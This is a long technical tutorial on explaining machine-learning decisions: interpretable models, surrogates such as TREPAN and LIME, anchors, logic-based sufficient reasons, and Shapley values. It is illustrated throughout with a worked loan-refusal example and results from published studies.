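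This is a strong argument against simple models that claim to stand in for the whole black box, but an explanation can be incomplete without being false. "Without the missed payment, the bank would have approved Ana" is exactly true of the loan model, even though that sentence couldn't replace the model. Anyone who can run a black box could check the same kind of statement about it.

Rudin also objects that explanations leave out too much. She shows two maps of the image regions that a network used, one as evidence that a photograph shows a Siberian husky and the other as evidence that it shows a flute. The maps look nearly identical, so the husky map cannot explain why the network chose one answer over the other. A short explanation is not necessarily a bad one, since Miller found that people want only one or two causes.

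The computer scientist Zachary Lipton has objected that even a simple kind of model becomes unreadable when it gets large enough. Caruana and colleagues ran into this problem with a second model, which has 4,456 terms and predicts whether patients will return to hospital within 30 days. They showed the six terms that added most to the risk of each of three patients. Those contributions are exact, whereas those from an approximation of a black box may not be, but the reader still sees only a tiny part of the model. Only experiments can show whether people make better decisions with a readable model.

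Rudin also argues that black boxes are hard to combine with outside knowledge. COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current crime, and she suspects that many judges do not know this. With the loan formula, an officer who knows that Ana was in hospital can give back the 30 points she lost for the missed payment and approve her with 60. However, the officer could get the same result from a black box by running it again without the missed payment. If Ana had just been offered a better job, neither method would help much. The formula would show that job offers do not count, but not how many points one should be worth.

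The last premise is that complicated systems make human error more likely. If staff mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake. But these mistakes come from the length of the form, so a readable scorecard with 130 entries would have the same problem. Rudin herself notes that COMPAS would probably count as readable if its owner published it.

### When equally accurate models disagree

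Rudin suggests that accurate, readable models might be common because a limited amount of data rarely singles out one best model. She calls the set of models that come close to the best accuracy the *Rashomon set*, and argues that if this set is large and varied, it probably contains a simple model. She presents this as a suspicion, not a proof, and the *TabArena* results suggest that it holds for some datasets and not others.

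The same argument makes it harder to speak of *the* reason for a decision. Suppose a scorecard gives two points for a high income, one for savings and one for a clean payment record, and approves anyone with three or more points. It makes the same decision as the bank's formula for all eight kinds of applicant, but it has no interaction, so savings add one point whatever the applicant's income. Nobody could tell which of the two the bank was using from its decisions alone. Ana's comparisons with Ben and Carla hold under both, because they depend only on who gets a loan.

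Other models fit the past equally well and treat Ana differently. Suppose that the bank has records of 20 earlier applicants like her, and that ten repaid and ten defaulted. Either refusing or approving all 20 would produce ten mistakes. The rule "approve everyone with a high income", which ignores missed payments, is then exactly as accurate as the bank's model, and it gives Ana her loan. The bank might still prefer to refuse, since a default usually costs more than a lost customer, but that is a judgement about costs, not something the model learned from the data.

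Real models diverge in this way too. In the heart-disease study, the EBM's predictions had a correlation of 0.99 with those of the tree-based methods but only 0.83 with those of the foundation models, although all were about equally accurate. Some people near a cut-off would therefore get a different result depending on which model the clinic used.

Even a single method can produce different curves from the same data. In February 2024, InterpretML's developers changed how its EBM chooses the next feature to adjust, and they warn in the documentation that this may alter the curves. New data can also change them. *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines* (Fang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) shows how to draw a margin of error around each curve, which helps a reader decide which bumps to take seriously. In the pneumonia model, the risk jumps at around age 86, and Caruana and colleagues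 could not tell whether this was because doctors treated older patients differently or was an accident of fitting.

A faithful explanation of Ana's refusal therefore describes the model the bank chose, but another model might have served the bank just as well. To see how much the refusal depended on that choice, the bank could fit several models of similar accuracy and count how many refuse her. If they all do, the data firmly support the refusal, but if only some do, she was refused partly because the bank picked this model.

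## Approximating a complex model with a simpler one

A bank that uses a black-box model can fit a readable model that imitates it, called a *surrogate*. The surrogate learns from the black box's answers instead of from past outcomes, such as who repaid a loan, so a good one copies the black box's mistakes too. Its *fidelity* is how closely its answers match the black box's. A global surrogate imitates the black box for all cases, while a local surrogate imitates it only for cases similar to the one being explained.

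### A tree that imitates a network

TREPAN is an algorithm from the 1990s that builds a decision tree to imitate a neural network. Many earlier methods for extracting rules worked only with particular kinds of network, and some produced far too many rules to read. Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, ignored the network's internals and used only its answers to queries. TREPAN works as follows:

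1. It replaces the true outcomes in the training data with the network's answers.
2. It finds the leaf of the tree where a further split could raise fidelity most. To do this, it multiplies the share of cases that reach each leaf by the share of those cases on which tree and network disagree.
3. It invents extra cases that would reach that leaf and runs the network on them, so that it has at least 1,000 cases for choosing the split. Ordinary tree algorithms run short of data near the bottom of a tree.
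4. It splits the leaf with an *m-of-n test*, which a case passes if it meets at least m of n conditions.
5. It repeats this until each leaf almost certainly holds a single class, or until the tree has 15 splits.

The loan model's exact approval rule takes only two tests in this format, because "savings or a clean payment record" counts as a single 1-of-2 test.

On four datasets, TREPAN's trees agreed with their networks on 85.7% to 95.9% of test cases. They were also more accurate than trees that a standard algorithm, C4.5, learned directly from the data. For heart disease, TREPAN's tree classified 81.8% of patients correctly, compared with 71.0% for C4.5's tree and 84.5% for the network. For recognising stretches of DNA that code for proteins, TREPAN's tree had 10 splits and C4.5's had 155.

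### What a high average can hide

Fidelity is an average over cases, so it can be high even if the surrogate is wrong about the people who most need an explanation. The rule "approve everyone with a high income" agrees with the bank's model on seven of the eight kinds of applicant, but it is wrong about Ana. Its fidelity is 87.5%, within the range of TREPAN's results.

The problem is worse when the important cases are rare. Mestre, Albert and colleagues (2026) report in *Explainability Solution Space* that only about 0.08% of the 4.2 million transactions their fraud model scores each day are fraudulent. The error rates they give imply that the model flags roughly 3,900 transactions a day. A surrogate that called every transaction legitimate would agree with the model on more than 99.9% of transactions but disagree on all the flagged ones.

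TREPAN's method of choosing which leaf to split might not fix this. A leaf that receives 0.1% of cases and gets them all wrong has a priority of 0.001. A leaf that receives half the cases and gets 1% of them wrong has a priority of 0.005, so TREPAN would split it first.

Mestre and colleagues recommend fitting a surrogate tree once a week for compliance audits, because fitting one for each transaction is too slow. They give this method their top score for auditability, but they assigned the scores themselves rather than measuring them. An auditor who receives such a tree should at least ask for its fidelity on the flagged transactions alone.

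### Fitting a simple model around one case

LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, fits a new surrogate for each case. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, reasoned that a model too complex to summarise as a whole may still behave simply near one case. The method has five steps:

1. Describe the case in parts that people recognise, such as the words of a text, patches of an image or an applicant's features.
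2. Make thousands of altered versions by removing or changing some of the parts at random.
3. Run the model on each version.
4. Give more weight to versions that are closer to the original.
5. Fit a linear model to the weighted results, using no more than K parts. Its coefficients are the explanation.

In formal terms, LIME looks for the surrogate g that minimises

L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

where f is the model and x is the case. Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. In the usual version it is zero for a surrogate with up to K parts and infinite for a larger one. L is the weighted error over the altered versions z:

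L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))²

Here z′ is the description of z in recognisable parts. The weight of each version is

πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

where D is the distance between the version and the original. The *width* σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance.

LIME can expose a model that gets good results for bad reasons. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a classifier that distinguished online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy. The explanation for one post gave weight to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which are message header terms unrelated to religion. The team also deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using photographs in which only the wolves stood in snow. Before seeing explanations, 10 of 27 graduate students trusted it and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned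 snow. No comparison group looked at the photographs twice without explanations, so some of the improvement may have come from the second look.

### How the neighbourhood changes Ana's explanation

The loan model has only eight possible inputs, so a surrogate for Ana can use all of them and needs no random sampling. If all eight count equally, the best linear fit is

35 + 30H + 20S − 30M

This approximation gives Ana 35 points, though her true score is 30. It also makes income appear to matter more than savings. Acquiring savings would raise her true score to 60, and the bank would approve her. But the approximation would give her only 55 points, so she would conclude that saving cannot get her the loan.

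Now suppose that only Ana and the three applicants who differ from her in one feature count. Their scores are 30 for Ana, 10 with a low income, 60 with savings and 60 without the missed payment. The fit becomes

40 + 20H + 30S − 30M

This is exactly right for all four, and savings now matter more than income.

LIME's weights fall between these extremes. In the table below, the squared distance is the number of features that differ from Ana's. At a width of 0.75, an applicant who differs in one feature has a weight of 0.17, and an applicant who differs in two has a weight of 0.03. At a width of 1.5, the weights are 0.64 and 0.41.

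| Neighbourhood | Income | Savings | Missed payment | Predicted score for Ana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana and one-change neighbours | 20 | 30 | −30 | 30 |
| Width 0.75 | 22.9 | 27.1 | −30 | 30.4 |
| Width 1.5 | 27.8 | 22.2 | −30 | 33.1 |
| All eight equally | 30 | 20 | −30 | 35 |

Income overtakes savings at a width of about 0.95. If the bank limits the explanation to two features, Ana sees the missed payment and her lack of savings at the smaller width. At the larger width she sees the missed payment and her high income, so the explanation omits her savings, the one thing she could change.

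Both fits are valid. The equally weighted one describes each feature's average effect across all kinds of applicant, and the narrow one describes what would happen if Ana changed one thing. Ana needs the second, but a bank that sends her a list of coefficients may not tell her which fit they came from.

LIME's developers did not derive the width from a principle. *s-LIME* (2022) notes that the version for tables sets it to 0.75 without explanation, and that changing it can drastically alter the result. In a test on wine data, every coefficient became zero at a width of 0.1. A width that small gives the altered versions almost no weight, which leaves nothing to compare the case with. *Explaining the Explainer* (2020) found that the width also affects the size of the coefficients, so readers can't compare coefficients between explanations with different widths. Shapley values, which the next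 section covers, instead use weights derived from conditions that the explanation must satisfy.

### Unrealistic samples and unstable results

Changing features separately can produce impossible cases. If the bank's model used both monthly and yearly income, LIME might change one but not the other. The model's score for this impossible applicant would still affect the explanation. A dishonest developer can exploit this to hide how a model treats real people.

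In *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, Burger (2026) added random noise to five numerical features in US census records. The altered records described physically impossible people 73% of the time, mostly because their capital gains or losses were negative. Most people have neither, and noise pushes each zero below zero half the time, so about three-quarters of the altered records have at least one negative value. Making the noise follow the correlations in the data did not help.

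With a different set of features, LIME's own sampling produced impossible values only 0.2% of the time, but a detector flagged 35.9% of its samples as unusual, compared with 10.1% of real records the detector had not seen. Burger notes that unusual samples are not always a fault, because a developer may want to know how a model handles strange inputs. But they are a poor basis for telling applicants how the model treats people like them.

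LIME samples at random, so its explanation can also change between runs. *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation* (2026) repeated each explanation ten times. The explanations were very consistent when the task was detecting faults in energy systems. When a neural network predicted energy use, they varied more for buildings close to the boundary between two types.

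Burger's experiments suggest that checking a surrogate's fidelity will not reveal this problem. For each of 250 people, he fitted LIME's linear surrogate to records of similar real people. Redrawing those records changed the top-ranked feature 8% of the time. Shuffling feature values among the records changed it 16% to 20% of the time, but the surrogates' average error hardly changed. Two surrogates can therefore imitate a model equally well but rank different features first. Replacing the real records with LIME's own samples changed the top feature 90% of the time and more than doubled the error. LIME's samples also covered a wider area, so Burger does not attribute the difference to unrealistic samples alone.

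A local average can hide errors just as a global one can. Burger also fitted surrogates around 50 points where a neural network was almost evenly split between two classes. The average squared error was 0.0536 over the whole neighbourhood but 0.1094 close to the point, where only 4.3% of the test samples fell. At the points themselves, the surrogates' probabilities were off by 19 percentage points on average. LIME's usual errors may differ, because these were hard cases and the surrogates lacked LIME's extra weighting by closeness. Even so, a bank should check the surrogate's prediction for the applicant as well as its average fidelity.

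*Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020) proves that, apart from sampling noise, LIME gives a coefficient of zero to a feature the model doesn't use. So if LIME repeatedly gives an applicant's postcode a large coefficient, the model is using the postcode.

### Repairs to LIME

*Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025) catalogues nearly 50 variants of LIME, many of which target one of these faults. DLIME draws on real records near the case, which makes the samples more realistic and the results more stable. OptiLIME chooses the width automatically by balancing stability against fidelity. QLIME replaces the straight-line fit with a quadratic curve.

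More recent variants also change the surrogate. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) introduces HF-LIME, which samples closer to the case and fits a flexible curve. HF-LIME's error was lower and less variable than LIME's on every dataset and classifier tested. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) uses a tree that can follow a more complicated boundary.

It is hard to choose among the LIME variants designed to fix its problems. Knab and colleagues found no public code for half the variants, and many papers compare their method only with the original LIME.

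More flexible surrogates are also harder to read. If the surrogate for Ana included the interaction between income and savings, its coefficients would no longer depend on the width. But the surrogate would then be the bank's whole formula, which LIME was supposed to simplify. For a model with thousands of interactions, someone still has to decide which ones to leave out.

### Rules that anchor a decision

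Even an accurate linear explanation does not show where it stops applying. Given the sentence "This movie is not bad", LIME may show that "not" made a classifier's prediction more positive. A reader might then expect "not" to have the same effect in "not good". *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) replaced the coefficients with a rule that specifies when it applies. For this sentence, the rule is that if "not" and "bad" both appear, the classifier will almost always predict a positive review.

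An *anchor* is a set of conditions that the case meets and that nearly guarantees the same decision for other cases that meet them. For a rule A and a case x, two numbers describe it:

precision(A) = P(f(z) = f(x), given that z meets A)

coverage(A) = P(z meets A)

Here z is a randomly drawn case. The search looks for the rule with the greatest coverage among those with high enough precision, usually at least 95%. It starts with no conditions and adds them one at a time. It can only estimate precision by sampling, so it uses most of its queries on rules that are hard to rank. It keeps the ten best candidates at each step so that one bad choice does not ruin the search.

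If all eight kinds of applicant are equally common, the candidates for Ana include:

| Rule for "refuse" | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| No conditions | 62.5% | 100% |
| High income | 25% | 50% |
| No savings | 75% | 50% |
| Missed payment | 75% | 50% |
| No savings and a missed payment | 100% | 25% |

The last rule is Ana's anchor. Neither condition is enough alone, because the bank approved Ben without savings and Carla with a missed payment. The rule makes no prediction about anyone who has savings or a clean record.

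Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether 26 students could use anchors to predict a model's behaviour on new cases. The students could answer "I don't know". On one task, predicting a model's income classifications, students who had seen one anchor were right every time they answered, while those who had seen one LIME explanation were right 68% of the time. The anchor group also took less than half as long, but answered only 43% of the questions. The LIME group answered 89%, so it probably gave more correct answers in total. After a second explanation, the two groups were about equally precise on this task. Anchors are therefore most useful when a wrong guess about the model is worse than no guess.

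Anchors work less well near a decision boundary, where almost any change flips the result. When the model gave one person a 57% chance of earning over $50,000, the anchor needed nine conditions, including race, sex and country, so it covered hardly anyone else.

Anchors also depend on sampling. Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, rate both LIME and anchors 1 out of 5 for stability, though they base the ratings on their reading of the literature rather than new measurements. An anchor's precision also depends on the population. If only 4% of applicants without savings have both a high income and a clean record, "no savings" has a precision of 96% and passes as an anchor for Ana's refusal, even though the bank approved Ben.

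### Proving that a rule is sufficient

Logic-based methods replace the near guarantee with a proof. They look for a *sufficient reason*, a set of the case's features that fixes the decision whatever values the other features take. *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2019) translates a boosted-tree model into logical constraints. A solver program then searches for a counterexample, an input that matches the chosen features but gets a different decision. If none exists, the chosen features are a sufficient reason.

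To find a short reason, the method starts with all the features and tries to drop each in turn. Without Ana's income, every applicant who has no savings and a missed payment is still refused, so income can be dropped. Carla is a counterexample if savings are dropped too, and Ben is one if the missed payment is dropped instead, so both features must stay. These are the same features as in Ana's anchor, but this method proves that they guarantee a refusal.

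The result is *minimal*, meaning that no remaining feature can be removed, but it may not be the shortest reason. For an applicant with a low income, no savings and a missed payment, dropping income first could leave "no savings and a missed payment", while dropping the other two first could leave "low income". Both reasons are true and minimal, but the second is shorter.

Ignatiev and colleagues used proofs to check whether anchors hold for every possible input. The anchor for a pit viper was that an animal with no hair, milk, teeth or fins is a reptile, but the same dataset contains a toad that fits this rule and that the model classed as an amphibian. On two of five datasets, more than 99% of anchors had at least one counterexample. This figure doesn't measure how often anchors mislead people, because many of the counterexamples may never occur in practice and anchors are meant only to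 have high precision. But someone who reads an anchor as a guarantee will sometimes be wrong.

To prove a reason, the solver needs access to the model itself, whereas LIME and anchors need only its outputs. The proven reason can also be longer than the anchor. For the viper, it had six conditions instead of four. Finding a minimal reason takes about one solver call per feature and is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. Finding the shortest reason is believed to be harder still. Ignatiev and colleagues found that their run times on boosted trees were generally comparable to those of LIME and anchors, but exact solvers cannot handle large neural networks.

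In *FAME*, Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026) reduce the computation needed for neural networks by calculating limits on how far the output could move instead of finding its exact range. This lets them drop many features at once. They have to calculate the joint effect, because two features may each be safe to drop alone but not together. For the low-income applicant above, either income or savings can be dropped, but dropping both leaves only the missed payment, which doesn't guarantee the same decision because the bank approved Carla with a missed payment.

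The limits are cautious, so FAME's reasons are always sufficient but may include unnecessary features. It produced such reasons for a ResNet, a type of image network that exact methods could not handle. The guarantee covers only inputs within a chosen neighbourhood of the original, such as images in which no pixel changes by more than a small amount. Someone has to choose this neighbourhood, as with LIME, but FAME's reasons are certain to hold within it.

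## Dividing a score among its inputs with Shapley values

A linear surrogate only approximates the model, so the points it assigns may not add up to the applicant's real score. When all eight kinds of applicant counted equally, Ana's surrogate gave her 35 points instead of 30. *Attribution* methods assign each feature a share of a single score. Shapley values are a widely used kind of attribution whose shares always add up exactly.

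### From players to features

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced these values in 1953 as a way to divide the payout of a cooperative game. Imagine that the players join a team one at a time, and that each receives the amount by which the payout rises on joining. That amount can depend on who is already in the team, so Shapley averaged it over every possible order of joining. Player i's share is

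φᵢ = Σ [ |G|! (n − |G| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(G ∪ {i}) − v(G) ]

where n is the number of players, v(G) is the payout that a group G would earn without the others, and the sum covers every group that does not include i. The factorials give the fraction of orders in which exactly the members of G join before i.

Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, list four properties, or *axioms*, that only this division satisfies:

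- *Efficiency*: the shares add up to the whole payout.
- *Symmetry*: two players who add the same amount to every group get equal shares.
- *Dummy*: a player who adds nothing to any group gets nothing.
- *Linearity*: if two games are added together, each player's share is the sum of that player's shares in the two games.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built on earlier uses of this idea to create SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations). The features are the players and the model's score is the payout. Unlike a team missing a member, the loan model cannot compute a score without an income, so each absent feature needs a substitute value. The simplest substitute is the value from a *reference case*, another real or invented applicant with whom the explanation compares Ana. Then v(G) is the score of a mixed applicant who has Ana's values for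 the features in G and the reference's values for the rest.

### Ana against three references

Suppose the reference has a low income, savings and no missed payment, and so scores 50. Ana differs in all three features. Replacing the reference's values with hers, one at a time, changes the score as follows:

| Order of replacement | Income | Savings | Missed payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, savings, missed payment | +40 | −30 | −30 |
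| Income, missed payment, savings | +40 | −30 | −30 |
| Savings, income, missed payment | +20 | −10 | −30 |
| Savings, missed payment, income | +20 | −10 | −30 |
| Missed payment, income, savings | +40 | −30 | −30 |
| Missed payment, savings, income | +20 | −10 | −30 |
| **Average** | **+30** | **−20** | **−30** |

In the top row, the high income raises the score from 50 to 90, the loss of savings lowers it to 60, and the missed payment lowers it to 30. The order matters because income and savings interact, so a high income adds 40 points for someone with savings and 20 for someone without.

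Now suppose the reference applicant has a low income, no savings and no missed payment, and scores 40. Income gets +20 and the missed payment gets −30. Savings get zero because neither applicant has any.

The bank could also compare Ana with each of the eight kinds of applicant and average the results. Savings would get 0 against the four kinds without savings, −20 against the two with savings and low incomes, and −30 against the two with savings and high incomes, for an average of −12.5.

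| Reference | Reference score | Income | Savings | Missed payment | Ana's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low income, savings, clean record | 50 | +30 | −20 | −30 | 30 |
| Low income, no savings, clean record | 40 | +20 | 0 | −30 | 30 |
| Average of all eight | 45 | +12.5 | −12.5 | −15 | 30 |

All three rows are correct, but the middle one is easy to misread. The zero for savings means only that Ana and the reference do not differ in savings, not that saving would have made no difference. Saving would have raised her score to 60 and got her the loan. Counterfactual explanations identify changes like this that would have reversed the refusal.

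*The many Shapley values for model explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) suggests giving refused applicants a reference that matches them on everything they cannot change. If Ana can't change her income for now or undo her missed payment, her reference is Carla, and the whole difference between their scores comes from savings. An applicant who receives a list of attributions without the reference can't tell which comparison the bank made.

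Averaging over many references avoids picking one, but the resulting values explain something few applicants ask about. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) points out that the values explain why a score differs from the average, and that there may be no case with the average score. Here they explain why Ana got 30 rather than the average of 45, which none of the eight kinds of applicant scores. Ana wants to know why the bank did not approve her, and it would also refuse an applicant who scored 45.

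### Two ways to fill in an absent feature

When the reference is a whole population, there are two ways to fill in the absent features. *Independent* filling draws them from the records without regard to the features already known:

v(G) = E[ f(x_G, X_rest) ]

*Conditional* filling draws them only from people who match the case on the known features:

v(G) = E[ f(X) | X_G = x_G ]

Here E is an average over the population, x_G is the known values and X_rest is the values to fill in. The two ways of filling in values give different results when features are correlated. Suppose the bank also records whether applicants live in a wealthy district. The model doesn't use this, but in the records it always matches whether they have a high income. Independent filling gives the district zero and leaves Ana's other values at +12.5, −12.5 and −15. With conditional filling, knowing that Ana lives in a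 wealthy district reveals that she has a high income, so it raises her expected score from 45 to 60, just as knowing her income would. Income and district then get about +6.7 each, savings get −13.3 and the missed payment gets −15.

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) uses a similar example to argue for independent filling. Its model copies one input and ignores a second that always equals the first, yet conditional filling divides the credit equally between them. Janzing and colleagues regard a model's inputs as causes of its output, so they measure an input's effect by setting it to a value and leaving the others alone. Lundberg and Lee had defined SHAP with conditional filling and used independent filling only as an easier approximation, but Janzing and colleagues think SHAP should have been defined with independent filling.

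Conditional filling also needs more data than most organisations have. If nobody else in the records shares any of the applicant's exact values, every feature gets the same attribution. Sundararajan and Najmi produced this result by adding a tiny amount of noise to data on diabetes patients. Smoothing the data helps, but the attributions then depend on the amount of smoothing chosen. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) notes that the conditional distributions are typically unknown, so one must be estimated for each group of features.

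The case for conditional filling is that independent filling, like LIME's sampling, tests the model on people who do not exist, such as low earners in the wealthy district. Such cases were absent from the training data, so the model's scores for them may be meaningless. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, using artificial data with 20 features. The data included outliers, each with five features that were inconsistent with the other fifteen, so a correct explanation had to rank those five highest. Independent filling got this wrong for a quarter of the outliers when the data had little noise and for two-thirds when it had the most noise. Conditional filling made far fewer errors.

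Independent filling can also hide discrimination. Frye and colleagues retrained an income-prediction network with a penalty for depending on sex. The new network made the same predictions as the original for 98.5% of people, but with independent filling the overall attribution for sex fell to zero. With conditional filling, the two networks had similar explanations. A bank could do the same by replacing income with district in its formula. Every applicant on record would keep the same score, but income's attribution under independent filling would be zero.

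Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice depends on the question. They trained a model of loan defaults on data from the lender LendingClub, ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, and replaced up to ten of them, one after another, with the population average. Following the ranking from independent filling lowered the predicted risk much faster. This was bound to happen because, as *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) points out, the independent value of a feature in a linear model equals the change from setting it to its average.

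Conditional filling did better when the aim was to learn about the world. Chen and colleagues took gene measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. Their model tended to rely on one gene from each correlated group. Conditional filling spread the credit to the others, so its ranking recovered more of the 40. The results from independent filling also improved when they fitted the model with a different method, which spreads weight across correlated genes.

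For Ana, independent filling is the better choice, because moving to the wealthy district would not change her score. Conditional filling is more useful to an auditor who suspects that district stands in for ethnicity, although checking the correlation directly would also work. Neither method accounts for one feature changing another, as when a higher income lets someone build up savings. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) adds these indirect effects, but someone has to specify which features affect which.

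### Reducing the cost

An exact calculation needs v(G) for every group of features, and n features form 2ⁿ groups. Ana's case has only eight groups, but the fraud model has 87 features, and Aas and colleagues put the practical limit at about ten. The problem is NP-hard in general, according to *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022).

*KernelSHAP* works with any model. Lundberg and Lee proved that LIME's regression produces Shapley values if each group has the weight

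(n − 1) / [ C(n, |G|) × |G| × (n − |G|) ]

where C(n, |G|) is the number of groups of that size. The method therefore has no width to choose. The weight is infinite for the empty group and for the full one, which forces the explanation to start at the reference score and end at the applicant's own. For Ana, the other six groups each have a weight of 1/3, and the regression returns +12.5, −12.5 and −15.

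With more features the weights become very uneven. Among ten features, a group of one has 70 times the weight of a group of five, so most groups barely affect the result. KernelSHAP saves time in four steps:

1. It draws a sample of groups, favouring those with large weights.
2. For each group, it keeps the applicant's values for the features in the group and fills in the others from a sample of records, called the *background*.
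3. It runs the model on these mixed applicants and averages their scores to estimate v(G).
4. It fits the regression to the estimates.

This can still be slow. With ten features and 100 background records, the 1,024 groups require about 100,000 model scores per applicant. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026), one such run for 9,000 people took about 24 hours on a single graphics processor, or roughly ten seconds per person.

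TreeSHAP is much faster but works only with decision trees and sums of trees. If a group lacks the feature that a branch tests, the algorithm follows both sides and weights each by the share of training cases that went that way. *Consistent feature attribution for tree ensembles* (2017) compares the method to sending all 2ⁿ groups down the tree at once. The algorithm records what proportion of the groups reaches each leaf. It can then add up the results from all the trees because of the linearity axiom.

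*Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) gives the running time as proportional to TLD², where T is the number of trees, L the largest number of leaves in a tree and D the depth. If the fraud model's 250 trees had 64 leaves each and a depth of six, that would be 576,000 steps.

TreeSHAP fills in absent features in a way that falls between independent and conditional filling. Frye and colleagues found that its results were close to those of independent filling but gave extra credit to the most predictive feature, which trees tend to test first. The SHAP software has since added independent filling for trees.

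### Do the axioms make SHAP the right explanation?

Lundberg and Lee argued that SHAP is the only additive explanation with three desirable properties: the attributions add up to the score, absent features get zero, and a feature's attribution never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes more. LIME can violate these properties, as it did when Ana's points added up to 35.

Sundararajan and Najmi found a gap in the proof. A method that always replaces features in the same order also has the three properties. With the 50-point reference, such a method would explain Ana's score using only the top row of the table, with contributions of +40, −30 and −30. Excluding such methods requires the symmetry axiom, which Lundberg and Lee had considered redundant.

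Even with symmetry, the axioms give a unique answer only after someone has fixed the payouts v(G). The three explanations of Ana's score each satisfy all four axioms for their own reference, and so do the results of independent and conditional filling. It may surprise people that the district is not a dummy player under conditional filling, since the model never uses it, but the district adds information to some groups.

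Kumar and colleagues call the choice between the two kinds of filling a catch-22, since one depends on impossible cases and the other on extra modelling. They also show that conditional attributions depend on which columns someone includes. Listing the unused district changed the attribution for Ana's savings from −12.5 to −13.3, though the model stayed the same. Chen and colleagues reply that both kinds of filling are meaningful when they suit the question. This is a good defence of SHAP as a set of tools, but it means giving up the claim that the axioms alone identify the right explanation.

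Kumar and colleagues also question the linearity axiom. Without it, one could divide the difference equally among all features that have any effect. Against the 50-point reference, Ana's three features would each get about −6.7, including the high income that helped her. Linearity rules out this absurd result, but Shapley values can be just as uninformative when a model multiplies its inputs. If two independent inputs average zero and a case has the values 100 and 0.1, their product is 10 and each gets 5, even though one is 1,000 times the other.

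One reply is that neither input achieves anything without the other, so their effect belongs to the pair. *SHAP interaction values*, which *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* defines, report such joint effects separately. For features i and j, they average the quantity

v(G ∪ {i, j}) − v(G ∪ {i}) − v(G ∪ {j}) + v(G)

over the groups G that contain neither. Against the average reference, income and savings give 45 − 60 − 35 + 45 = −5 when G is empty, and 30 − 45 − 20 + 30 = −5 when G contains the missed payment. The method divides the −5 equally between the two features, which leaves separate effects of +15 for income and −10 for savings. The missed payment keeps its −15. These are the same terms that the explainable boosting machine learned.

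Interaction values show how much of an attribution comes from a combination of features, but they make the explanation longer. The fraud model's 87 features, for example, form 3,741 pairs. Interaction values also depend on the reference, so savings still get zero, both alone and in combination, when the reference is the 40-point applicant.

Shapley values can also be hard to act on. Kumar and colleagues point out that a Shapley value averages many comparisons, while people usually want a single comparison. Ana's −20 for savings averages three losses of 10 and three of 30, and no applicant in the table gains or loses 20 points through savings alone. The sign can mislead too. Kumar and colleagues describe a model with one input, f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², where x has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Someone with x = 1 scores 2 against an average of 0, so the attribution is +2. That person may decide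 to raise x further, but 2 is the maximum score, so any change to x lowers it.

A carefully chosen reference answers part of this objection. If the reference differs from Ana in only one feature, as Carla does, there is nothing to average, and the −30 for savings is exactly what Ana would gain by having them. If it differs in two or more features and those features interact, their Shapley values are averages again.

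Another criticism is that Shapley values can disagree with the sufficient reasons that logic-based methods prove. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) calls a feature relevant if it is part of a sufficient reason for the prediction, and shows that exact Shapley values can give relevant features zero while giving irrelevant ones credit. The loan model has a similar case. Ana's income was not part of her sufficient reason, so it is irrelevant to the decision, but against the 40-point reference it gets +20 while savings get 0.

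Defenders can reply that the two methods measure different things. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) answers that researchers had promoted Shapley values by promising that features without influence get zero. That promise holds for features the model ignores, as long as missing values are filled in independently. The model does not ignore Ana's income, which raised her score, but not by enough to change the decision. The criticism is strongest when a bank presents attributions for a score as the reasons for a refusal.

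The dummy axiom also rules out credit only for features that the model ignores, not for those that are meaningless in the real world. Katakam (2026), in *AGOP-IxG*, added random noise features to artificial data, and SHAP gave them between 16% and 50% of the total attribution, though the networks may have used them. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, prove that one SHAP explanation reveals nothing about a decision tree's other predictions unless the tree's depth is limited.

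### How much the results vary

KernelSHAP's sampling can change an explanation even when the model and the applicant stay the same. Hwang and colleagues give an example from a German credit dataset in which a network confidently rejects an applicant. In one run, the three main features were the credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration. In another, they were savings, the current account and credit history.

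The study ran KernelSHAP five times per person, with a new sample of 100 background records each time. For a neural network trained on a larger credit dataset, the top feature differed in 42.9% of comparisons between two runs. On the German data and a diabetes dataset, the usual top feature came first in 96% to 97% of runs. The study did not control all of KernelSHAP's internal sampling, so the background records may not account for all of the variation.

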